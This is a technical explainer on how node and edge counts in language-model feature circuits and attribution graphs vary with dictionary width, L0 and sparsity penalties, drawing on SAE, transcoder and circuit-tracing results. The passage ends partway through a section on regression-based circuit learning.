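# How the number of nodes and edges in language-model feature circuits changes with dictionary width

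## Features, dictionaries and what is counted in a circuit

A feature circuit is a graph that describes how a language model arrives at an output. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that each ideally stand for something a person could name, such as base64 text or a plural subject. Its edges are the effects of one feature on another. Because features cannot be read directly from the model, researchers learn them by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations. The resulting collection of features is called a dictionary. A dictionary's width is the total number of features it contains, active or not, and researchers choose it before training. Published widths range from 512 features for a one-layer model to 34 million for a commercial one. Circuits for the same model and prompt can have different numbers of nodes and edges if they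 are built from dictionaries of different widths.

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

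### Why neurons make poor nodes

Neurons would be the obvious nodes, but many of them respond to more than one property of the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be convenient if each neuron responded to a single clean property.

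The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, where two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is on and a negative h means the second is, so a decoder that clips negative values to zero can recover both. It fails only when both are on and cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, that happens on a fraction p² of inputs, which is negligible for rare features. A purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works here because the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear, and dictionary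 methods rely on both.

A mixed neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions also produce mixed neurons if the directions are at an angle to the neuron axes. The neuron is the wrong unit to count in a circuit whether or not there is superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. It takes an activation vector x and computes

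$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder first gives each feature an activation. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. The average number of features active on one token is called L0. Later designs replace the ReLU. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, so L0 can be set directly, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

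SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as x = x̂ + ε(x), where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε(x) is the error. In their SAEs, which have 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions, the error was 1 to 15% of the variance.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call a learned dictionary component a latent and reserve "feature" for the property of the model that it may capture. Most work on circuits calls the component itself a feature. The distinction matters for counting because a dictionary with 30 million learned components is no evidence that the model has 30 million corresponding properties.

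An SAE describes a state of the model, and a circuit also needs the steps between states. Tracing an SAE feature through an MLP means going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds for one input only. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get round this by changing the training target. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. It can then stand in for the MLP, and the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, becomes a simple product:

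$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Here z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. Only z_i depends on the prompt, because the dot product of d_i and e_j is fixed by the weights.

A per-layer transcoder writes to the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reconstruct the MLP output at layer ℓ as

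$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where a^{ℓ'} holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ'. A per-layer transcoder would keep only the last term of the sum.

The type of dictionary changes the graph even at equal width. On a prompt that requires naming Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the per-layer graph of Ameisen and colleagues had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but if the underlying model does amplify the signal step by step, the CLT graph doesn't show this. Comparisons across widths therefore have to use the same type of dictionary.

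### Two kinds of graph

A *sparse feature circuit* explains how a model does a task. In one example from Marks and colleagues, the model reads "The teacher" and must give "is" a higher probability than "are". The partner prompt is "The teachers", and the metric is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. A node is one SAE feature, or one SAE error, at one token position. Where the prompts do not share a template, the method sums over positions, so a node is not tied to a single position. The method estimates how much the metric would change if the node took its value from the partner prompt, averages this over many examples, and keeps the nodes above a threshold. An edge represents the part of one node's effect that passes through another node, and edges have their own threshold. An error node is the whole vector ε(x) at one place in the model, with as many dimensions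 as the activation itself, so a single error node can contain any number of features that the SAE failed to find.

An *attribution graph* describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effects between transcoder features linear. The nodes are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the output logits and the error nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t has weight a_s · w_{s→t}, where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the combined strength of all linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. The weights of a feature's incoming edges sum to the input of its activation function. Each error node represents the difference between the actual MLP output at one layer and position and the transcoder's reconstruction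 of it. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an effect can't be traced back past them. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

### Four counts that are easy to confuse

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

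"The number of features" is ambiguous because splitting can affect the number in the dictionary, the number active on a token and the number active over a whole task differently. Suvorikova and colleagues model a clean split as one in which exactly one child is active wherever the parent was. A split into three then adds two features to the dictionary and none to the number active on a token. Over a whole task, however, all three children will be active at some point. In their model of absorption, a specific feature takes over a general one's role on the inputs they share, which lowers the active count because only one feature is active where two were before. Real dictionaries are messier than either model, and Bricken and colleagues saw features both split and merge between widths.

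| Count | Nodes | Edges | How width enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | All learned features, including any that never fire | All pairs of features that the weights connect | Directly: nodes equal the width, and pairs grow with its square |
| Active on a prompt | Features with nonzero activation, at each token | Direct effects among those features | Only through L0, which also depends on the sparsity setting |
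| Important to the output | Active features with a sizeable effect on the answer | Effects on the paths that lead to the answer | Through how finely the dictionary divides an effect, and how much it recovers from the error |
| Kept after pruning | Features that pass a cutoff | Effects that pass a cutoff | Through everything above, filtered by the cutoff rule |

The counts in the first two rows can differ by orders of magnitude. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many features were also dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead features made up roughly 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. A 32-fold increase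 in width therefore produced about an 11-fold increase in live features, from about 1 million to just under 12 million.

Ameisen and colleagues note that in a dictionary of millions of features that all read from and write to the same residual stream, every feature has some connection to every other, including pairs that never fire together, so counting connections is a poor way to learn what the model computes. On a given prompt, their CLTs have on the order of a hundred active features per token, so twenty tokens give about 2,000 feature nodes and just under two million pairs. Their default pruning, which keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, typically cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about 500-fold. A published edge count therefore depends far more on the cutoff than a node count does.

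The counts in the last two rows can move in opposite directions, even though the rows look alike. Suppose a feature has an average effect of 0.3 on a task, and a wider dictionary splits it into three children that each fire on a third of the examples, with the same effect when they fire. Each child then has an average effect of 0.1. A fixed cutoff of 0.2 keeps the parent but drops all three children, so the circuit shrinks even though the model hasn't changed and more features now matter. A rule that keeps enough features to reach a given share of the total effect could keep all three children, and the circuit would grow.

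### What a wider dictionary could do to the graph

The counts may level off as the dictionary widens. If a model uses a limited number of features on a given prompt, a wide enough dictionary will contain the ones that matter, and widening it further will add features that are inactive on that prompt. Shi and colleagues describe such a plateau for a different method, which decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. The number of components in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. For transcoders in the same comparison, the number of live features tracked the size of the dictionary at both widths tested. This is only weak evidence against a plateau in graphs, because it counts features that are live anywhere in the data, not those active on one prompt.

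The counts could also keep growing as dictionaries widen, probably because features split. Training can favor splitting even when the data has no further structure to capture. Shi and colleagues cite a test on synthetic data drawn from two clusters, where a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty strengths. If real dictionaries behave like this, the extra nodes in a circuit reflect the training objective as much as the model.

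Added features could also take over computation that the error nodes held. An attribution graph has one error node per layer and position at any dictionary width, so a wider dictionary can reduce the weight of the error nodes in the full graph but not their number. A small graph may be small only because a few error nodes hide most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the prompt requested malware in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. More feature nodes on such a prompt would be an improvement because they would expose computation that the error nodes had hidden. If features are taking over from error nodes, the share of influence that runs through error nodes should fall as the feature count rises, which distinguishes this effect from feature splitting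 alone. Both can happen at once, but features can take over from error nodes only until no error remains.

Bricken and colleagues see no way to search or enumerate a large model's internal states unless those states can be broken down into parts that people can understand one by one. If every wider dictionary adds more parts, no single dictionary can list all the parts needed to describe the whole model.

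## Active features per token: how width and the sparsity penalty set the raw graph

An attribution graph contains only the features that are active on its prompt, so before pruning, the number of feature nodes is roughly the number of tokens times L0. Dictionary width can change the size of the raw graph only by changing L0. Dictionaries of 300,000 and 30 million features give raw graphs of the same size if they have the same L0. Whether width changes L0 depends largely on the rule that keeps activations sparse during training.

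### From L0 to nodes and edges

Ameisen and colleagues allow an edge between two features only if the source is in an earlier layer than the target, and at the same token or an earlier one. Suppose a prompt has T tokens, the dictionary covers D layers, and every layer has the same number of active features, L0/D per token. There are T(T + 1)/2 ways to choose the two positions and D(D − 1)/2 ways to choose the two layers, so the number of allowed pairs is

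$$E \approx \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\cdot\frac{D(D-1)}{2}\cdot\left(\frac{L_0}{D}\right)^2 = \frac{T(T+1)}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)L_0^2 .$$

The number of nodes grows in proportion to L0, and the number of edges grows with its square. The table applies the formula to the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on each of two models, the small 18-layer research model 18L and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLT for 18L covers 17 layers because the first layer has no MLP. The Haiku rows assume 20 layers, but assuming 40 instead would raise the pair counts by less than 3%.

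| CLT | Tokens | Feature nodes | Allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, L0 = 88 | 10 | 880 | 0.20 million |
| 18L, L0 = 88 | 20 | 1,760 | 0.77 million |
| Haiku, L0 = 235 | 10 | 2,350 | 1.4 million |
| Haiku, L0 = 235 | 20 | 4,700 | 5.5 million |

On prompts of equal length, the Haiku graph has 2.7 times as many nodes as the 18L graph and about seven times as many possible edges, because possible edges grow with the square of the number of nodes. The gap shows how much a change in L0 matters, but it isn't evidence about width, since the graphs come from different models. The same quadratic growth applies to methods that train for sparse Jacobians, since two dictionaries with k active features each have at most k² active pairs on a token.

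In real dictionaries, active features are spread unevenly over the layers, but this hardly changes the result. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several CLTs on the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base. In the most uneven one, the busiest layer held about 6% of the active features. The factor 1 − 1/D, which would be 0.97 for an even spread, is still at least 0.94 in that case.

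Error nodes and token embeddings add fewer edges. A ten-token prompt on 18L has 170 error nodes, one per layer and token, and about 39,000 possible edges from error nodes to features. The number of these edges grows only in proportion to L0.

Papers also use L0 in two ways. For a CLT, it usually counts active features across all layers. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, report an L0 of 360, an average of 10 for each of the 36 layers. For an SAE or a per-layer transcoder, L0 covers one layer, so the node count depends on the sum over layers. A model with 42 layers and an SAE with an L0 of 50 at each layer would have 2,100 active features per token, about nine times as many as the Haiku CLT.

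### How the training rule ties L0 to width

TopK removes the link between width and L0 because it sets L0 directly to k, the number of features it keeps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the training loss therefore needs no sparsity penalty. Zhuo and colleagues extend the rule to CLTs by pooling the features of all layers and keeping the 360 with the highest scores on each token. A feature's score is its activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors. The total is fixed, but training determines how the nodes are distributed across layers. Layer 16 has 14.4 active features per token on average, and the last layer has 0.9.

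A variant called BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token (L0) across a batch, but lets the number vary from token to token. Outside training there is no such batch, so researchers select features using thresholds estimated from training data, and L0 can change. In Zhuo and colleagues' BatchTopK CLT, L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 in use.

The other common rules put a price on activity and let L0 settle during training. The L1 penalty of the earliest SAEs charges for the total size of the activations. It also shrinks every active feature towards zero, so the SAE understates how strongly features are present. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, charge for the number of active features instead. Their JumpReLU SAEs minimise

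$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 ,$$

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features active on the token and λ is the price of each one. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that lies between the two. Each feature i costs

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\,a_i\right),$$

where a_i is its activation, w_i is all of its decoder vectors joined together and c is a constant. For weak activations the cost rises with the activation, as in L1. For strong ones it levels off at λ, which makes it nearly a charge per feature.

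When the sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each active feature, activating a feature on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. A wider dictionary can raise or lower L0. Some of its new features may capture information that the narrow dictionary failed to reconstruct, which raises L0 if they reduce the squared error by more than λ. Other new features may represent common combinations. For example, one feature for red triangles can replace a feature for red and a feature for triangles, which lowers L0. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to learn such combinations.

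*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the theoretical limit of the second effect. A wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one feature per data point, which means an L0 of one. Simple data can reach this limit with few features. An optimal dictionary for a two-dimensional, cross-shaped dataset needs only four features, one for each arm, even if 30 are available. Language-model dictionaries are probably far from the limit. The largest Haiku CLT had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, more than 500 tokens per feature. Theory does not determine whether L0 rises or falls at realistic widths.

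A newer penalty aims at a chosen L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replace the charge per feature with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^{*}\right)^2 ,$$

where L0* is the target. Researchers can then ask for the same L0 at every width, although they may not get it. Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with this penalty and a target of 360, and it ended at 452. The pressure on L0 is proportional to the distance from the target, so it fades as L0 comes close, and the benefit of better reconstruction then outweighs it. An L0 of 452 instead of 360 means 26% more nodes and about 58% more possible edges, at the same nominal width.

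### L0 in dictionaries of increasing width

Ameisen and colleagues trained two series of CLTs. In the 18L series, they increased the number of features, counted over all layers, from 300,000 to 10 million and kept the sparsity penalty constant. Reconstruction error fell while L0 stayed roughly fixed, and the largest CLT had an L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5%. A prompt's raw graph therefore stayed about the same size while the dictionary grew 33-fold.

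For Haiku, by contrast, L0 rose with width across CLTs of 300,000 to 30 million features unless the researchers also raised the penalty. With the higher penalties, L0 and error both fell as the CLTs grew, and the largest had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. The raw graphs would therefore have grown at a constant penalty, but they shrank because the researchers gave up some of the gain in reconstruction to reduce the number of active features.

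The two models may differ because of how much error remained in each CLT. Even the largest Haiku CLT missed about a fifth of the target, so new features could still reduce the error enough to be worth activating. This is a guess, because the two series also differ in width range and training data. Ameisen and colleagues also trained larger CLTs for more steps, and L0 can keep falling for a long time under a sparsity penalty. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Its L0 dropped below 100 a third of the way through training and kept falling. If longer training also lowered L0 in the CLTs trained by Ameisen and colleagues, it would have reduced the rise on Haiku and could have hidden a small rise on 18L.

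Zhuo and colleagues object that L0 changes along with width in the results of Ameisen and colleagues, so their effects cannot be separated. The objection is strong for Haiku, where the sparsity penalty also changed, but weaker for 18L, where L0 barely moved. A rise in L0 can also inflate counts of the features that matter to the output, because there are more active features to choose from.

Lieberum and colleagues provide a cleaner series, with widths doubling from about 16,000 to 524,000 features and the same sparsity penalties at each width. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. On the 9B model, the SAEs with λ = 0.0006 have an L0 of about 50 across this 32-fold range of widths. The narrowest SAE was trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion.

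L0 is the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, so for L0 to stay constant as the dictionary widens, the average frequency must fall. With an L0 of 50, the average feature fires on about one token in 330 in the narrowest SAE and one in 10,500 in the widest. Lieberum and colleagues measured the frequencies on 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most of the distribution shifted lower with width, but a cluster of features that fire extremely often remained. Such features make up a disproportionate share of L0. In the widest SAE, one that fires on half of all tokens contributes as much as about 5,000 average features. They also appear repeatedly across graphs, whatever the prompt is about. McDougall and colleagues later added a penalty on frequency and eliminated all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

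With TopK, researchers can vary width alone. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and kept an average of 10 active per layer. The unexplained share of the variance fell as width to the power −0.16, or about 11% per doubling. In a separate sweep at the largest width, doubling L0 lowered the unexplained share by about 9%. In the first sweep, the raw graph had the same number of feature nodes at every width, but a larger share of the computation ran through them as width increased.

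If both power laws hold together, doubling the width would let L0 fall by about 57% without increasing the reconstruction error, and the number of possible edges would fall by about 80%. This estimate is rough because each sweep covers only a fourfold range and nobody fitted the two laws jointly. The effect of width on the raw graph depends on what is held constant. The graph keeps its size if L0 is constant and should shrink if the error is constant. At a constant sparsity penalty, it stayed level for 18L and Gemma 2 9B and grew for Haiku.

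Google's later suite, for the Gemma 3 models, uses the same L0 targets across dictionary widths. McDougall and colleagues list residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features at four depths, each with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The per-layer transcoders at those depths have the same three targets at widths up to 256,000. CLTs exist for the two smallest models, at about 256,000 and 512,000 features, with targets of 50 and 150. Comparisons of graphs across these widths still need to account for the L0 that each dictionary reached. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes the "medium" setting as an L0 of 30 to 60. Dictionaries at opposite ends of that range would differ twofold in nodes and fourfold in possible edges.

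### Dead features and effective width

Dead features count toward a dictionary's nominal width but add no nodes or edges to any graph, so comparisons across widths can mislead if many features are dead. The share of dead features rose with width in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, and *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports the same tendency in SAEs for a model that segments medical images.

The training rule also affects the size of the raw graph. Zhuo and colleagues compared CLTs with 32,768 features per layer and counted a feature as dead if it had not fired in roughly the last 8.2 million tokens. With JumpReLU, 41.2% of the features were dead, against about 3% with the TopK rules. The JumpReLU dictionary therefore had around 19,000 live features per layer and the TopK dictionary around 32,000, despite their equal nominal width. JumpReLU also had the higher L0, so its live features fired about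 twice as often on average. Its raw graphs are larger but draw on a smaller set of features.

Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die if the penalty brings L0 down too fast. They keep features alive with an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. The dead count also depends on how many tokens the test covers. A feature for a very rare topic might fire once in 20 million tokens and count as dead in both Templeton et al.'s and Zhuo et al.'s tests, but still add a node to the graph when that topic comes up.

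### Choosing an L0

Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. That is a sensible practical choice, but if L0 sets the size of the raw graph, the size of their raw graphs partly reflects what people found readable.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs in use are below it. They tested this on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In one test, the data came from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, while one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also learned mixtures, although many of its features were still correct.

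At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE, whose features were mixed, had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). When L0 is too low, minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors mixed features over the true ones. The resulting graph has fewer nodes, but each node can stand for parts of several things, so a small raw graph is not evidence that the computation is simple.

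A high L0 can make rare features respond less consistently to paraphrases of the same text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) notes that practitioners usually raise width and L0 together, and separates their effects by training TopK SAEs at three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, and three values of k, from 32 to 128. Going from the lowest k to the highest improved reconstruction but lowered the sensitivity of rare features, tested on paraphrased text, by 14.8 percentage points. Changing the width shifted sensitivity by only about 1.9 points. The share of activations near the cutoff between kept and dropped rose from 10% to 54% as k increased, but stayed flat across widths. Many of the nodes that a higher L0 adds to a graph may therefore appear or disappear with small changes in wording.

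The correct L0 probably also depends on width. A narrow dictionary lacks some of the features that a wide one contains, so fewer of its features should be active on a given token. If so, a sweep at constant L0 keeps the node count fixed but makes L0 too high for the narrow dictionaries, too low for the wide ones, or both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the correct value without knowing the true features. Mixed features share components, so their decoder vectors point in more similar directions. In the synthetic tests, the average similarity between decoder vectors was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, their method picked the same L0 at which the SAE's features were best at detecting known concepts. L0 was not chosen this way in any of the width series above, so their raw node counts reflect a sparsity setting at least as much as the number of features the model uses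 on a token.

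## Sparse feature circuits: how many nodes a task needs

Most of the features active on a prompt have little to do with any one task. Marks and colleagues estimate how much each feature changes the model's answer and keep those above a cutoff. Their node counts therefore depend on the task and the cutoff, as well as on L0.

### How the method chooses nodes and edges

The method places SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. It replaces each activation x there with the SAE's reconstruction plus the error ε(x). This sum equals x, so the model's output stays the same, but researchers can change one feature while holding the others fixed.

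The importance of a node a is its indirect effect on a metric m:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a) = m\big(x_{clean}\mid do(a=a_{patch})\big) - m(x_{clean}).$$

In the agreement example, x_clean is "The teacher", x_patch is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The do(·) notation means that the researchers run the model on "The teacher" but set node a to the value it has when the input is "The teachers". If the node encodes that the subject is plural, m rises.

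An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by assuming that m responds linearly to each node:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{atp} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{clean}}\,(a_{patch}-a_{clean}).$$

The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For an SAE feature with decoder vector v_i, it multiplies the gradient ∇ₓm · v_i, which is the sensitivity of the metric to the feature's direction, by the change in the feature's activation between the two prompts. A feature with the same activation on both prompts therefore scores zero. At a given layer and token, only features active on at least one of the two prompts can have a nonzero score, so there are at most about 2 × L0 candidates, however wide the dictionary is. Tokens before the first difference between the prompts add no candidates, because their activations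 are the same on both prompts.

A gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when a large change to the node would matter. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over N = 10 points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{ig} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{clean}+(1-\alpha)a_{patch}}\,(a_{patch}-a_{clean}), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

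The extra computation grows with N and with the model's depth, since nodes that feed into one another need separate passes. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of most nodes accurately but underestimated them in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for their circuits.

Marks and colleagues hold the error term ε(x) constant when they estimate a feature's effect. If they recomputed it as x minus the reconstruction after every change to a feature, the error term would cancel the change exactly.

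The node threshold T_N applies to the absolute value of a node's average effect, so the circuit also includes features that push the model towards the wrong verb. The estimated effect of an edge from node u to a later node d is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d\;(u_{patch}-u_{clean}),$$

where ∇_u d treats every node between u and d as a constant and so captures only the direct effect. The edge threshold T_E is about a tenth of T_N in the agreement circuits.

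### Subject-verb agreement in two models

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb follows the subject directly ("The parents"). In the others, the subject and verb are inside a relative clause, or a relative clause or prepositional phrase separates them ("The secretaries near the cars"). They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit C preserves by its faithfulness,

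$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric when every node outside the circuit takes its average value, and m(∅) is the metric when all nodes do. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's average result. Lowering T_N adds nodes and traces out a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The test sentences were new, and many early features respond to particular words that these sentences might not contain, so Marks and colleagues left out the first third of each circuit when they measured faithfulness.

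"Sparse Feature Circuits" studies two models: Pythia-70M, a small open research model, and Gemma 2 2B. It uses SAEs trained for the paper on Pythia and existing SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues on Gemma.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 26 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Active features per token, summed over all SAEs | about 1,900 | about 7,800 |
| Nodes that explain most of the agreement behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
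| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the interpreted relative-clause circuit | 86 | 223 |
| Features in the profession circuit | 67 | 46 |

A task thus needs far fewer features than neurons, and only a small share of the active features. On a six-token prompt, the L0 values in the table imply roughly 11,000 active features in Pythia and 47,000 in Gemma. The circuits that explain most of the behaviour would contain about 1% of these features in both models. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only two models and the four sentence types differ in length.

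The node counts make the comparison with neurons look clearer than it is, because feature circuits include error nodes, each of which can hold far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues repeated the test without the residual stream's error nodes, performance dropped severely, and adding more features could not bring it back to its former maximum. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so an error there affects more of the model. The count of 100 or 500 nodes therefore applies to circuits that include error nodes.

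In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues noted that error nodes tended to account for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They gave no figures and did not attribute the difference to dictionary width.

Far fewer nodes are needed to break the behaviour than to reproduce it. Removing only a few nodes left the model unable to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. A few features seem to be bottlenecks for information about grammatical number, while many others each contribute a little.

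The circuits that people have interpreted explain much less of the behaviour. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues tuned the threshold to get circuits that were small enough to label by hand and still had a faithfulness above 0.2. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, so about four-fifths of the measured behaviour depends on nodes outside them. They show a plausible algorithm: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause, and later features promote the matching verb.

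The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes, almost as many as the 100-node circuits that explain most of the behaviour. The figure of 100 is an average over the four sentence types, so agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the other three. Faithfulness could also rise steeply with node count in this range. In either case, a node count is hard to interpret without the faithfulness at which it was measured.

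### Nodes that change from example to example

Averaging a circuit over a dataset can hide differences between examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this on Gemma 2 2B with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (choosing which of two people received something), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC science exam. They used only residual-stream SAEs, one for each of the 26 layers. Each SAE had 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984, and an L0 as close to 100 as possible.

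Between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example (2.5% to 7.3% of the total) had a nonzero attribution score. These are the features whose activation differed between the original prompt and an altered one, so their number depends mostly on L0 and on how much of the prompt the alteration affected. They are candidates for the circuit, and most have little effect.

Li and Subramani defined the circuit for each example as the 10% of candidate features with the highest scores, about 1,100 to 3,100 features. Their circuit for a whole task contains the features that appear in at least half of the per-example circuits. These task circuits had 226 features on average and covered only 17.3% of a typical per-example circuit. Coverage was 41% for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for indirect objects, but only 2 to 5% for Boolean logic and the two ARC sets. When they required a feature to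 appear in three-quarters of the examples, coverage was at most 8.4% on any task.

The shared features still mattered on four of the six tasks. Li and Subramani set them to zero, left the SAE errors in place, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen candidates. The difference was 57 to 75% of the original accuracy on addition, the colour questions and both ARC sets. There was almost no difference on Boolean logic, but the model was already close to guessing there.

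On indirect object identification, removing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. An averaged circuit could therefore have hundreds of nodes and still omit the features that select the name.

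Feature splitting can produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the same task in GPT-2 small in which at least ten features together represented which name came first. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlapped, and people could not see what the prompts in a set had in common. A rule that keeps only features shared by half the examples would discard all of them if each set covered less than half of the prompts.

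Li and Subramani also found that feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which averaged 2,242 neurons. Part of this gap comes from how the circuits were defined. Each example's neuron circuit included the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons in the model, or about 24,000, while its feature circuit included the top 10% of only the features with a nonzero score. Removing the 226 features did nearly as much damage as removing the 2,242 neurons, which is more informative than the difference in size.

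### Counting nodes and edges by regression

Estimating effects one edge at a time becomes expensive with large dictionaries. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso, which needs no interventions. They record feature activations over many prompts and predict the features of one layer from those of the layer before:

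$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \;\lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

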